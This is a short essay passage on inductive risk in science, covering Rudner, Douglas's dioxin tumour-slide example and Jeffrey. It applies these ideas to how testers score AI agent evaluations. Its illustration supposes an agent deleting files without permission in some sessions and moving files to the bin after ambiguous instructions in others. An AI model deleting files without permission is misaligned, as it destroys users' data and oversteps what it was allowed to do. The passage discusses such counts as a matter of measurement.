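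Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% must first accept that figure as right, and so must decide when the evidence for it is good enough. Heather Douglas extended the point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rats' livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Someone who counts doubtful slides as showing tumours is less likely to miss a cause of cancer but more likely to judge a harmless dose dangerous. The consequences of error can therefore affect a result before anyone calculates a probability.

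People who score AI tests make similar choices. Suppose an agent clearly deletes files without permission in 2 of 10,000 sessions, and in another 6 it moves files to the bin after an ambiguous instruction. The failure rate is 2 or 8 in 10,000, depending on whether the ambiguous sessions count as failures. Jeffrey's division of labour still works fairly well if the testers publish both counts and the transcripts of the six ambiguous sessions. A hospital could then count those sessions as failures, and a hobbyist with good backups could ignore them.
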